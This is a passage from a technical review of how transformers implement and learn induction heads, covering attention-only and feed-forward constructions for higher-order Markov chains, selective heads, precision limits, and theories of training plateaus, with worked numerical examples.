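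The last row uses a beginning-of-sequence token. D'Angelo and colleagues give this token a vector with 1/S in every entry, so attending to it adds the same probability to every possible next token. To get a pseudo-count of 1 in the example, as in the add-one smoothing described earlier, the token needs as much weight as three exact matches. It then receives half of the attention and contributes 1/6 to each of A, B and C. The three real matches receive 1/6 each, which raises B to 1/2 and C to 1/3.

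For k = 2, the circuit can also use partial matches. In the earlier ten-token example, A C A B D A C D C A, counting only exact matches of the context "C A" predicts B with certainty. Suppose instead that each matching token multiplies a candidate's weight by 10. The exact match gives B a weight of 100. C gets 10 at position 7, where only the most recent token matches, and another 10 at position 9, where only the older token matches. The remaining candidates match neither token and have a weight of 1 each, which gives A a total of 3 and D a total of 2. The prediction becomes 80 per cent B, 16 per cent C, 2.4 per cent A and 1.6 per cent D.

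Standard n-gram smoothing would not make the match at position 9, because it drops the oldest tokens first and so never matches an older token while ignoring a newer one. The attention head scores each lag separately and can use any combination of them.

### How trained models compare with the construction

D'Angelo and colleagues compared this construction with a trained disentangled transformer and a standard one of width 64, on two tasks with second-order chains. Each model trained for a million steps to predict only the token that follows the sequence. They measured error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and true distributions, which is zero when the two are identical.

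In the first task, every context had its own independent, uniformly random distribution over next tokens. Without a beginning-of-sequence token, the construction with β = 100 behaved like exact counting and did badly on short sequences. When β varied with sequence length, its error was close to the best possible, and the trained models smoothed in a similar way. With a beginning-of-sequence token, even sharp matching was nearly optimal. The trained model attended to exact matches and this token, as the construction does.

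In the second task, contexts that ended in the same token had related distributions, so a partial match was evidence about the next token. All three kinds of model performed about equally well and clearly beat every fixed pseudo-count the researchers tried. The construction did so with only β₁ and β₂ trained. The trained models spread their attention over full and partial matches even when a beginning-of-sequence token was available.

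The disentangled models predict well on these chains without feed-forward layers, so those layers aren't necessary for good predictions here. They may still have contributed in the standard transformer. The evidence that training finds the circuit is weaker for the task without a beginning-of-sequence token, because the trained disentangled model whose weights the researchers display started with its first-layer heads already set to copy. Training could change those heads, but only the second layer had to develop from scratch.

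The βs and κ that minimise the average prediction error are still unknown. For k = 1, D'Angelo and colleagues derive the approximation β ≈ ln(1 + (T − 2)/(αS)), where α is the desired pseudo-count. Longer sequences contain more non-matching positions, so matching has to be sharper to keep their combined influence constant. In the eight-token example with α = 1, the formula gives a matching position 3 times the weight of a non-matching one, rather than 10 times. The estimates are then 6/13 for B, 4/13 for C and 3/13 for A, close to the add-one values but higher for A, which is common in the sequence.

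For higher orders, the approximation also assumes that all contexts are equally common and independent. In the second task, training made β₁ larger than β₂, so a match on the most recent token counted for more. This weighting makes sense because contexts sharing that token had related distributions, but the researchers do not prove that it is optimal.

### The price in heads

The construction needs a copying head for every lag, and the width of its residual stream grows with k. *What One Cannot, Two Can* reports that Nichani and colleagues had earlier built a two-layer model with k heads for the same purpose. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves that, under an additional assumption, two attention-only layers with one head each cannot implement an induction head when k is 4 or more. Constructions with feed-forward layers can use fewer heads.

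The same approach works when the relevant tokens are not adjacent. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies cellular automata, grids of cells that update according to the states of their neighbours. Writing a grid as a sequence puts neighbouring cells far apart. One of the paper's two constructions uses a separate copying head for each relative location and no feed-forward layer in the first attention layer.

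In a one-dimensional automaton, each cell's next state depends on three cells: itself and its two neighbours. The construction needs four heads, because each position has to store the three cells that determined its own state and the three that determine the next cell in the sequence, and two of these overlap. A two-dimensional grid with nine-cell neighbourhoods needs 12 heads. The second layer then matches whole neighbourhoods and computes the same smoothed counts as before. On random rules absent from training, the two-layer transformers that Kazemian and colleagues trained came within 0.005 nats of the optimal predictor. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

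Counting each context separately is less useful when a sequence has hidden structure that connects its contexts. In an experiment in *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) used 16 tokens, each representing a pair of hidden symbols. The two symbols in a pair changed independently, and the assignment of pairs to tokens differed between sequences. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers did 0.134 to 0.143 bits per token worse than a predictor that knew the source. The gap was 0.124 bits for the best method that ignored the hidden pairs and 0.038 for the optimal method. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040. These were full transformers, so the comparison doesn't isolate attention, but it suggests that inferring a sequence's structure takes more layers than counting within a known structure.

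### Choosing which lag to copy from

Selective induction heads are a simple case of such inference. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) generate all sequences from one fixed table P of transition probabilities, which a model can store in its weights. For each sequence, they choose a lag k at random from a small set, and every new token depends only on the token k steps before it. The model has to infer the lag from the context to predict the next token.

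A model could treat this as a high-order Markov chain and count long contexts. With five tokens and a maximum lag of 3, however, it would need on the order of 5⁴ = 625 examples, while the training sequences have only 128 tokens. Their construction needs far fewer examples because it estimates only the lag. It has three attention layers and no feed-forward layers:

1. The first layer tests every allowed lag at every position. For lag k, the attention score is the logarithm of the probability in P that the token k steps back leads to the current token. The softmax undoes the logarithm and divides by the total over all lags. If the probabilities are 0.6 for lag 1 and 0.2 for lag 2, the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The head copies one-hot position vectors along with the tokens, which records each weight in a separate entry.
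2. The second layer averages these weights over the sequence. A single head reading every position would mix up the entries for different lags, so the construction uses one head per lag and spaces out the positions that each head reads. For lags 1, 2 and 3, the heads at position 10 read positions 10, 7 and 4, positions 9 and 6, and positions 8 and 5.
3. In the third layer, a head at the last position T considers position T − k + 1 for each lag k. It scores each position by the average weight for that lag, copies the token from the best one, and the output matrix looks up that token's row in P.

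The third layer gives lag k a weight proportional to exp(βaₖ), where aₖ is the average for that lag. The construction used in the experiments has β = 100. With averages of 0.6 and 0.4, the first lag's weight would be e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times the second's, so the head effectively copies a single token.

A selective head differs from an ordinary induction head in two ways. It uses evidence from the whole sequence to find the position to copy from, and the token it copies serves as input to a rule stored in the weights rather than as the prediction itself. The head therefore combines a lag inferred from the context with transitions stored in the weights.

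This score adds normalised probabilities, whereas the likelihood that a statistician would normally use to choose a lag multiplies the original ones. In long sequences, the score picks the right lag only if that lag has the highest expected score. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the true lag's expected score is at least as high as any other's when there are two lags, and when the tokens at the different lags are independent. For the general case, they rely on numerical checks.

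With enough heads, the construction matched maximum likelihood on the tasks tested, and so did trained three-layer models, both disentangled and standard. The trained models' first and third layers had nearly the same attention patterns as the construction's. Their second layer looked somewhat different, probably because there are many ways to combine the evidence. Two-layer models failed with every arrangement of heads tested, but these experiments don't prove that two layers are too few. Adding layers beyond the third brought no improvement.

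Trained models with fewer heads than lags did better than the corresponding construction, which has to discard some of the evidence. The trained models seem to store evidence from several lags in overlapping form, but the researchers could not work out how.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) extends the task so that several lags matter in the same sequence. Each new token depends on the token at a randomly chosen lag, and each sequence has its own lag probabilities. The model has to estimate these probabilities and use them to weight the prediction from each lag. With three lags and a vocabulary of five tokens, this source has 22 free parameters, compared with 500 for a general third-order Markov chain.

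D'Angelo and Flammarion's three-layer construction needs only one head per layer. Position-dependent value vectors give each lag its own entry, so the second layer can average over all positions without mixing up the lags. The resulting lag weights have the same exponential form as in the selective head. They show that these weights are exactly the result of one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method that multiplies each probability by an exponential factor and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Starting from equal weights, this step gives a first-order approximation to the optimal predictor. Three-layer models trained from scratch closely matched the construction's predictions and attention patterns, and deeper models performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

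## What nonlinear feed-forward layers add in theory

The attention-only circuit for contexts of k tokens uses one copying head for each lag. A single head can gather the same context by summing the tokens with a different weight for each position, but the second attention layer must then compare compressed vectors instead of separate tokens. Layer normalisation makes that comparison possible, and a feed-forward layer can compute one of the two vectors being compared.

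### Packing a context into one vector

If a head spreads its attention evenly over two positions, the contexts "C A" and "A C" both average to half A and half C. *Transformers on Markov Data* uses unequal weights to preserve the order. In its full proof, the newest token has weight 1, the one before it 3, the next 9, and so on up to 3^(k−1) for the oldest. The softmax divides each weight by the sum of the weights, w = (3^k − 1)/2.

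For k = 2, the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. "C A" becomes 0.25 A + 0.75 C, and "A C" becomes 0.75 A + 0.25 C. When a token occurs more than once, its weights add up, but the total still determines its positions because no two sets of distinct powers of 3 have the same sum. With k = 3, a token with weight 10/13 must be in both the oldest position (9/13) and the newest (1/13).

An attention head can produce these weights from distance alone. Its score rises by ln 3 with each step back, so the softmax gives each position in the window three times the weight of the one after it. Adding a large constant to all scores inside the window makes the weights outside it negligible.

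An induction head needs two packed vectors, a query and a key. The query at the last position T must describe the last k tokens, including the current one. The key at a candidate position i must describe the k tokens before i, because the head copies the token at i. If uₙ is the packed context that ends at position n, and vₙ is the one that ends at n − 1, then position i is a match when vᵢ = u_T. Matching uᵢ with u_T would find the last token of the earlier context, not the token after it.

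The construction in *Transformers on Markov Data* has three layers with one head each. The first layer computes uₙ, the second computes vₙ, and the third compares them. Its feed-forward layers only extract these vectors from the residual stream so that layer normalisation can rescale them. The residual stream has width 6S + 3 for a vocabulary of S tokens, regardless of k.

### Why the comparison needs normalisation

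A packed vector contains every token of the context, but an ordinary dot product can score a different context above an identical one. For example, the query for "C A" is 0.25 A + 0.75 C. Its dot product is 0.625 with an identical key and 0.75 with the key for "C C", so a head using these scores would attend more to the wrong context.

Layer normalisation solves this by giving both vectors length 1. Their dot product is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 only when they point in the same direction. Since the entries of every packed vector sum to 1, two packed vectors point in the same direction only if they are equal. Standard layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, so the construction stores each vector next to its negative to make the mean zero.

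Without this step, packing fails for longer contexts. *Transformers on Markov Data* derives the limit on two attention-only layers mentioned earlier by assuming that every head before the last layer attends by position alone. With binary tokens and one head in the first layer, each position then holds two summaries, the current token and one weighted sum of tokens. A score built from these summaries compares two contexts through a matrix of rank at most 2. For the score to be highest only when all k tokens agree, the matrix would need rank at least k − 1, which is impossible when k is 4 or more.

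More heads or layers relax the limit. The bound rules out an induction head of order k if the product of (number of heads + 1) over all layers before the last is at most k − 2. So with one head per layer, the necessary depth grows with the logarithm of k. The paper also gives an attention-only construction with logarithmic depth, in which each gathering layer doubles the window of tokens represented at each position.

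In a two-layer model trained on first-order chains, first-layer attention hardly changed from one sequence to another, so the assumption about position held well. On higher-order chains, the trained attention patterns depended somewhat on the tokens, which makes the bound less reliable for predicting what trained models can do.

### Replacing a head with a threshold

*What One Cannot, Two Can* first shortens the three-layer construction by computing uₙ and vₙ side by side, with two heads in the first layer and one in the second. If the second layer normalises its queries and keys, the model needs no feed-forward layer. Packing and normalisation thus account for most of the reduction in heads, from k to two, and the feed-forward layer removes one more.

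The two packed vectors have nearly the same content. To get from vₙ to uₙ, the network has to drop the oldest token, multiply the remaining weights by 3 and add the current token:

uₙ = 3vₙ − (3^k/w) · oldest + (1/w) · current

Here "oldest" and "current" are one-hot vectors. The current token is already in the residual stream. For k = 1, uₙ contains only that token, so a first-order induction head doesn't need this step. For larger k, the oldest token is hard to find because a linear map cannot determine which entry of vₙ contains it.

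A threshold can. The oldest token's weight is 3^(k−1)/w, which is always more than 2/3, so the other tokens together have less than 1/3. One ReLU unit per vocabulary token, each subtracting the same threshold, leaves only the oldest token positive. Take k = 2 and the sequence b, a, c, where c is the current token:

| Step | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| vₙ, from the attention head | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
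| Subtract the threshold, 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Apply ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Normalise, which gives the oldest token | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Start again from 3vₙ | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Subtract 2.25 times the oldest token | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 0.25 times the current token, which gives uₙ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The normalisation in the fourth row matters when tokens repeat. If the sequence were b, b, c, the ReLU output for b would be 0.75 instead of 0.5, and normalisation would turn either value into 1.

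The weights in the paper's appendix follow these steps, except that the coefficient of vₙ is printed as 3/w where it should be 3. With the printed value, a would be about 0.19 and b would be negative, but the error doesn't affect the theorem.

The appendix sets the threshold at (3^(k−1) − 1)/(2w), which equals the combined weight of all the newer tokens. This leaves no margin for rounding when those tokens are identical, as is always the case for k = 2, where there is only one. Any threshold between 1/3 and 2/3 would work for every k and be more robust. Using powers of 3 creates this gap. Powers of 2 also give each context its own vector, but the oldest token's weight and the combined weight of the others then both approach 1/2 as k grows.

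This construction is deeper than a standard transformer in one respect. It puts three ReLU layers between the two attention layers, or two if the second attention layer normalises its queries and keys. A standard model has only one there. That would be enough to isolate the oldest token, since the function

3 max(0, x − 1/3) − 3 max(0, x − 2/3)

is 0 when x is below 1/3 and 1 when x is above 2/3. Two hidden units per vocabulary token can therefore replace the threshold and the normalisation after it, and the output matrix can do the subtraction. The remaining requirement is normalisation of the queries and keys.

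### What the second head sees

The earlier ten-token example, A C A B D A C D C A, ends in the context "C A". For k = 2, the second head compares this context with the two tokens before each candidate:

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | D | A | C | D | C | A |
| Two tokens before it | A C | C A | A B | B D | D A | A C | C D | D C |
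| Cosine with the query | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The head multiplies these cosines by a scale factor before the softmax. As the factor grows, all the attention moves to the exact match at position 4, which gives the conditional k-gram estimate.

With a moderate scale factor, the partial matches get odd weights. Position 9 shares only the older token with the query and scores 0.9, while position 7 shares only the newer token and scores 0.1. Positions 3 and 8 score 0.6 because their contexts contain the query's two tokens in reverse order, even though neither token matches at its own lag. At a scale factor of 10, position 9 would get 37 per cent of the exact match's weight.

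In experiments by D'Angelo and colleagues on related contexts, training gave more weight to a match on the most recent token, but these cosines do the reverse. The packed code is therefore better suited to exact counting than to that kind of smoothing.

At the start of the sequence, position 2 has only one token before it, an A, so its packed vector is the same as for the context "A A". To exclude positions without a full context, the first head also writes a number that depends on how many earlier tokens the context contains. For k = 2, the number is 7.5 for a full context and 3 for a single token. The second head's score includes the product of the numbers at the two positions, which strongly favours full contexts. A variant in *What One Cannot, Two Can* omits this number and has a small error that disappears as the sequence gets longer.

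### The cost in precision

Packing saves width but requires higher numerical precision. In the k-head circuit, each additional matching token raises the score by a fixed amount, whereas in the packed vector the newest token's share shrinks by about a factor of 3 each time k increases by one. *Transformers on Markov Data* proves that the normalised vectors of two different contexts are at least 3^(−k) apart. The cosine depends on the square of that distance, so the guaranteed gap in scores shrinks by a factor of 9 with each increase in k.

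The following figures compare a context of k identical tokens with one that differs only in its newest token. The last column shows how large the scale factor must be for an exact match to get 100 times as much attention as this near miss.

| k | Newest token's share | Cosine | Scale factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.949 | 90 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.9997 | 14,000 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.99999995 | 100 million |

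At k = 8, the cosine is at the limit of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, in which numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. *What One Cannot, Two Can* shows that, in general, a number of bits per parameter proportional to log T + k is enough to keep the error on the order of 1/T for a sequence of length T. This linear growth in k is modest in theory, but in practice models train and run at fixed precision, so this particular code would stop working at some order.

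A wider feed-forward layer could remove the second head's need for a huge scale factor, though neither construction uses one this way. Each entry of a packed vector is a sum of powers of 3, and enough ReLU units could convert it back into k separate entries of 0 or 1. The second head could then compare the tokens lag by lag, although the first head's weights would still have to be precise.

### Similarities that a dot product misses

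The constructions so far require exact matches. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, E and colleagues (2024) consider heads that retrieve a continuation when two contexts are merely similar, and ask which similarity functions need a feed-forward layer.

If tokens are vectors of real numbers and their similarity is a dot product after a linear map, a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers can approximate the induction head at any sequence length. For contexts of several tokens, dot-product similarity requires more heads in the first layer but still no feed-forward layer.

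A general similarity function g(x, y) is different. Wang and colleagues decompose it into a sum of products,

g(x, y) = σ₁φ₁(x)ψ₁(y) + σ₂φ₂(x)ψ₂(y) + …

where each φ and ψ is a function of one context only. The feed-forward layer after the first attention layer approximates the most important of these functions at every position. The second attention layer then multiplies and adds them, which is what a dot product does.

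For example, the times 23:30 and 00:30 are only an hour apart, but as numbers, 23.5 and 0.5, they are far apart. If a feed-forward layer converts each time into the cosine and sine of its angle on a 24-hour dial, the dot product of two such pairs is the cosine of the angle between the times. It is 0.97 for 23:30 and 00:30, and −1 for 12:30 and 00:30. Two functions are enough for this similarity, but a more irregular one would need many.

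Wang and colleagues bound the typical error by a term that falls with the number of heads, plus a term proportional to

L^(1/(1+2α)) / M^(α/(1+3α)),

where L is the length of the sequence, M is the number of hidden units and α is larger for better-behaved similarity functions. For α = 1, this is L^(1/3)/M^(1/4), so a sequence twice as long needs about 2.5 times as many hidden units for the same guarantee. This is an upper bound on the error and does not prove that a smaller layer would fail.

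How much this matters for language models depends on the kind of similarity. Because the vocabulary is finite, a query-key matrix with one-hot embeddings and a wide enough head can store any table of similarities between single tokens. This includes antonyms, which Wang and colleagues mention as something a general similarity could capture. The case for a feed-forward layer is stronger when several tokens have to be judged together. Suppose two contexts count as similar if both of their tokens match or if neither does. Attention over separately stored tokens adds up one contribution per pair of tokens, and no such sum can rank both of these cases above the case where only one token matches. A feed-forward layer makes this ranking possible by combining the two tokens before attention compares the contexts.

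They also suggest that a feed-forward layer after the attention layers could combine the induction head's output with a prediction from stored statistics through a nonlinear function, instead of just adding them. The networks whose training they analyse have no feed-forward layers, so this suggestion is only about what a transformer can represent.

### Selecting which earlier tokens to compare

A longer context isn't always a better one to match. If the next token depends only on the tokens one and three steps back, requiring the token in between to match as well discards useful examples. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, assign the choice of lags to the feed-forward layer. Their model has three parts:

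1. The first attention layer has one head for every lag in a window. Each head copies the token at its own lag.
2. The feed-forward layer builds features from combinations of the copied tokens. It has a trainable weight c for every set of lags up to a maximum size.
3. The second attention layer has one head, which compares these features at the last position with those at each earlier position and averages the tokens it finds there.

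When the first layer copies cleanly, the comparison in the second layer comes to

score = Σ c(S)² · match(S) / Σ c(S)²,

where S runs over the sets of lags, and match(S) is 1 if the two contexts agree at every lag in S and 0 otherwise. With a window of three and sets of at most two lags, there are seven weights, including one for the empty set. If only the weight for lags 1 and 3 is nonzero, the head ignores lag 2 completely. If no earlier position matches, it averages all the tokens after the initial window.

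The layer computes the feature for "A at lag 1 and C at lag 3" as the product of two entries that are each 0 or 1. A single ReLU unit can detect one such combination, as shown earlier, but covering them all takes one unit for every pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that would be 2.5 billion units for a single pair of lags. Chen and colleagues write the layer as a polynomial, so their results don't show how a feed-forward layer of normal size would manage with fewer units.

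The best set of lags in their theory maximises a modified form of mutual information. For each context, this measure multiplies how much the tokens at those lags reveal about the next token by the probability of the context, which falls as the set grows. It then averages the results.

As a small example of the balance, suppose there are two possible tokens. In half of the sequences, each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, and in the other half it differs with probability 0.9. The model has to infer from the context which kind of sequence it has.

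| Lags compared | Information about the next token | Average probability of the context | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Adding lag 2 to lag 1 brings no new information and makes matches rarer, so lag 1 alone is best. The criterion can also leave out a lag that influences the next token if that influence is too weak to make up for the lost matches.

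Once training has set the weights c, the selection is the same for every sequence, unlike in a selective induction head.

Attention can do this kind of selection without a feed-forward layer. In the attention-only construction by D'Angelo and colleagues, setting a lag's β to zero removes that lag from the comparison. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the second attention layer has only one trainable number, its overall sharpness, so the selection has to happen before it. They prove that training reaches a clear division of labour, but this is partly a consequence of how they built the model. The product features do add the ability to give no credit for partial matches, even when attention is not very sharp.

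### Signs of packing in trained models

*Transformers on Markov Data* also reports training results for standard transformers with one head per layer. Edelman and colleagues had found that their single-head models did no better than bigram statistics on higher-order chains. With longer training, two-layer models reached low error on chains up to order 4, and three-layer models up to order 8, the highest order tested.

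The order-4 result goes beyond what the lower bound allows for two attention-only layers with one head each. This suggests that the nonlinear layers help, but there are other possible explanations. The first head might attend partly by content, which the bound excludes, or the model might predict well without an exact induction head. The order-8 result is also hard to explain with the packed code, because ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a scale factor near 100 million. Those models may gather or compare the context in some other way.

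*What One Cannot, Two Can* provides more direct evidence from attention maps. The researchers trained a two-layer, single-head model based on GPT-2 on random third-order chains with two possible tokens. For k = 3, the construction predicts that the first layer gives 8 per cent of its attention to the previous token, 23 per cent to the token two back and 69 per cent to the token three back. In the trained model, attention rose steadily over these three lags and dropped to zero beyond them. The second layer attended mostly to the positions that an exact third-order match would select.

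The rise with distance is a fairly specific sign that a later step has to remove the oldest token. Weights that fell with distance could encode the order of the tokens just as well, but the oldest token would then have the smallest share, and a single threshold could not isolate it. The match is only qualitative, however, because the paper describes a rising pattern but not the ratio of 3 between neighbouring lags.

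The maps also don't show how the feed-forward layer works. With two possible tokens and k = 3, there are only eight contexts, or 16 combinations of a context with the current token. A feed-forward layer could store a separate response for each combination without learning a general rule for removing the oldest token. A larger vocabulary would make this harder.

An intervention could test the mechanism more directly. At the last position, the first head picks up the token k steps back. This token is irrelevant to the prediction, and in the construction the feed-forward layer cancels it. If a trained model works this way, changing that token should normally have little effect on the second head's query. Ablating the hidden units that do the cancelling should make the query depend on that token.

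## Which of these solutions training reaches

A previous-token head and an induction head lower the loss only when they work together. The induction head needs the previous-token head's record of the preceding token to find a match, and nothing else in the network uses that record. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to how much a small change would lower the loss, so both heads change very slowly at the start of training. The loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops sharply.

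Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a toy problem in which a model has to learn a product of three vectors. The simplest version has three numbers, a, b and c, and the loss ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent increases a at the rate (1 − abc)bc, which is close to zero while b and c are small. If b and c are already 1, the rate is 1 − a, and the loss falls smoothly from the start. The table shows how long the unlearned numbers take to reach 0.5 when the others are fixed at 1:

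| Numbers still to learn | Starting from 0.1 | Starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Two | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Three | 8.1 | 98 |

Starting closer to zero hardly matters for a single number, but with three it makes the wait about 12 times as long.

### Early observations and a first proof

Models trained on random Markov chains learn a simpler solution before the circuit forms. Edelman and colleagues observed three stages: the model first predicts all tokens with equal probability, then uses the single-token frequencies in the context, and finally switches rapidly to bigram statistics. The frequency solution is easy to reach because it needs only one attention layer that averages over the whole context.

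This easier solution may also delay the better one. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where single-token frequencies were not useful, the models learned the bigram solution faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. They also found that, in a simplified linear model, the first layer's learning signal depends on how close the second layer is to its final weights.

Their analysis predicts that partway through training the first layer begins to favour all odd distances, although only distance 1 is useful in the end. They then saw this in real transformers. Chains with two states suggest why. A chain that tends to repeat its state and one that tends to alternate are both likely to be back in the same state after two steps, so looking back two tokens doesn't distinguish them. Looking back three tokens does, though less reliably than looking back one.

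*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) gave an early proof that training can find both heads. In its task, each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. The parent's position is the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities change from one sequence to the next. A first-order Markov chain is the case where the parent is always the previous token.

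In this setup, training adjusts two tables of attention scores, one between positions in the first layer and one between tokens in the second. For each position, the gradient on the first table is largest at the entry for the position's parent. The size of that entry's gradient equals the χ² mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of how far they are from being independent. No other earlier token is as informative as the parent, so the first layer learns to attend to the parent. The second layer then learns to match more sharply.

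Nichani and colleagues avoid the deadlock between the heads by training one layer at a time and giving the second layer a small matching weight at the start. The gradient on the first layer is proportional to this weight, so the first stage would never begin if the weight were zero. The proof shows that the learning signal points to the right position, but it does not show how long ordinary training would stay on the plateau.

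### A circuit with three numbers to learn

Musat and colleagues train both layers at once, starting with every weight at zero. The input is a list of N item-label pairs followed by a repeat of one item, and the model has to return that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors. Each item also has a random position vector, and its label has the same position vector with the two halves swapped, so the first layer can learn to link the item and label. The loss is the squared distance between the output and the correct label.

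The model is a disentangled transformer with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a linear output layer. If all vectors have length D, it has 28D² weights, which is about 115,000 for D = 64. Musat and colleagues prove that training uses only 19 dimensions of this space, whatever the values of N and D. The argument relies on symmetry:

1. Apply the same rotation or reflection E to all items and labels. Random vectors have no preferred direction, so the distribution of the data stays the same, and so does the average gradient.
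2. The transformation also turns each block G of the gradient that compares items or labels into EGEᵀ. Therefore G = EGEᵀ for every E.
3. Only a multiple of the identity matrix satisfies this condition, so a single number describes the whole block.
4. For position vectors, the fixed swap allows a second term, a multiple of the swap matrix. Blocks that mix content with position must be zero.
5. The initial weights are all zero, which fits this pattern, and every gradient step preserves it.

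The first layer has 3 remaining numbers, the second has 12 and the output layer has 4. The proof assumes that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data. With ordinary random batches, the trained weights still showed the predicted structure.

Only three of the 19 numbers became large in training, and together they form the induction circuit. α makes each label attend to the item before it, β makes the final item attend to the label whose retrieved item matches it, and γ copies that label to the output. When Musat and colleagues held the other 16 numbers at zero, the circuit formed slightly sooner, so training does not need any of them to reach the circuit in this task.

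The calculation of how long the circuit takes to form assumes that only α, β and γ change, that all input vectors are orthogonal and have unit length, and that the query is always about the last pair. Each of the three numbers counts as learned when it exceeds 1/2. Under these assumptions, γ is always learned first, followed by β and then α. The time for γ grows in proportion to N, while the times for β and α grow in proportion to N².

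The order arises because untrained attention layers average everything they can attend to. The correct label makes up about 1/(2N) of that average, so copying the average to the output is slightly better than predicting zero, and γ grows.

Once γ has grown, the second layer can improve by attending to the correct label. β can match the label's item because the first layer's average at that label includes it, again with a share of about 1/(2N). The gradient on β is the product of two small shares, so it's proportional to 1/N². When both β and γ are large, α has a strong gradient and grows quickly.

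The circuit's first step, attention to the preceding item, is therefore the last to develop in training. Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait for this step about four times as long.

### Two weak biases on the plateau

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies Markov chains with ten states and traces four circuits in trained networks, including the statistical induction head. Its theory of how that head forms assumes an unlimited supply of different chains, so the network can't memorise them.

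The symmetry between states allows a two-layer attention-only transformer to be reduced to eight numbers plus its preferences for different distances. Two quantities dominate training. The first, δ, is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token. The second, β, is how strongly the second layer matches the current token against what the first layer copied. On the plateau, both are zero, attention is uniform and the model predicts single-token frequencies.

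Training consistently reaches the induction head, in which β and δ are both positive. Gibson and colleagues show that the exact loss contains two small terms that tilt the loss surface toward this solution. These terms are missing from a rough calculation that replaces sums over the sequence with their expected values. In that calculation, the loss depends only on the product βδ, so making β and δ both negative would lower it as much as making both positive. The plateau would then be a saddle point, where the surface is flat but slopes down in some directions.

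The bias in δ exists because a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to a state after two steps. With ten states and uniformly random transition probabilities, the average probability of a return is 10.8 per cent instead of 10. The token just before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next token than the average earlier token. The first layer can use this through its direct path to the output, which the finished circuit doesn't use. Attention to the previous token thus starts to grow for a reason unrelated to induction.

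For β, suppose the current token is A and B often follows A. At each earlier B, the first layer's uniform average contains slightly more A than it otherwise would, because A often comes just before B. A second-layer head that gives more weight to positions whose averages contain more A will therefore attend more to B. The excess at position i is about 1/i, so the total over the sequence is about H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is roughly log N.

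Near the plateau, the two quantities grow at the rates

dβ/dt ≈ I·H_N/(3N) and dδ/dt ≈ F/(3N),

where I is a positive number that depends on the chains and F is about 0.08 for ten states. When β and δ reach about 1, the softmax makes attention much more selective and the loss falls abruptly. β grows faster and sets the pace, so the plateau lasts for a time proportional to N/log N.

This result applies when the model predicts only the token after the full sequence. Language models train autoregressively, predicting the next token after every prefix. Short prefixes give stronger signals, and averaging over all prefixes changes the time to about 2N/(log N)².

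Gibson and colleagues tested their explanation by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence after generating it. The new state has no special relation to the next token, so this removes the bias in δ but leaves the long-range statistics intact. The theory predicts that β will still grow in proportion to the training time t. Since δ can now grow only through its interaction with β, its rate of growth should be proportional to t, which makes δ itself proportional to t². Simulations of the reduced model matched both predictions.

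The resampling test supports their account of where attention to the previous token comes from. It also shows that the circuit can form without this bias. Nichani and colleagues had removed the same short-range correlation in their proof by drawing the last token independently of the others, and relied on the small initial matching weight instead.

The N/log N scaling also held in a two-layer transformer without its first feed-forward layer. For autoregressive training, the predicted scaling held in a more standard architecture with relative position biases, trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. The theory doesn't capture the effects of the more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings that large language models generally use.

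### Why the predicted times differ

Wang and colleagues derive a third scaling from a task that combines induction with the simpler rule of copying the token two places before the current one. Their model has six trainable parameters, and its tokens are drawn from a normal distribution. They train the first layer until it copies the previous token, then train the second.

During the second stage, the loss on the simple rule falls by at least 99 per cent while the loss on induction falls by at most 1 per cent. A plateau follows, and then the model learns induction suddenly. The length of the plateau is proportional to

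(1 + α*)² · L · log(1/σ) / w*²,

where L is the sequence length, σ is the initial size of the weights, α* is the importance of the simple rule relative to induction, and w* sets how selective the target induction head is. Raising α* from 1 to 3 makes the plateau four times as long.

The theories predict very different effects of a longer context. Here N counts item-label pairs for Musat and colleagues and tokens for the others:

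| Theory | Time grows as | Increase when N goes from 256 to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Musat and colleagues | N² | 16 times |
| Wang and colleagues | N | 4 times |
| Gibson and colleagues, predicting only after the full sequence | N/log N | 3.2 times |
| Gibson and colleagues, autoregressive | N/(log N)² | 2.6 times |

One reason is the amount of evidence in a context. In the item-label task, each item occurs only once before the question, so only one label contributes to the learning signal. That label's share of attention and its item's share of the first-layer average are each about 1/(2N). In a Markov chain with ten states, every state keeps recurring. Each position i receives about 1/N of the attention and contributes a signal of about 1/i, for a total of about (log N)/N.

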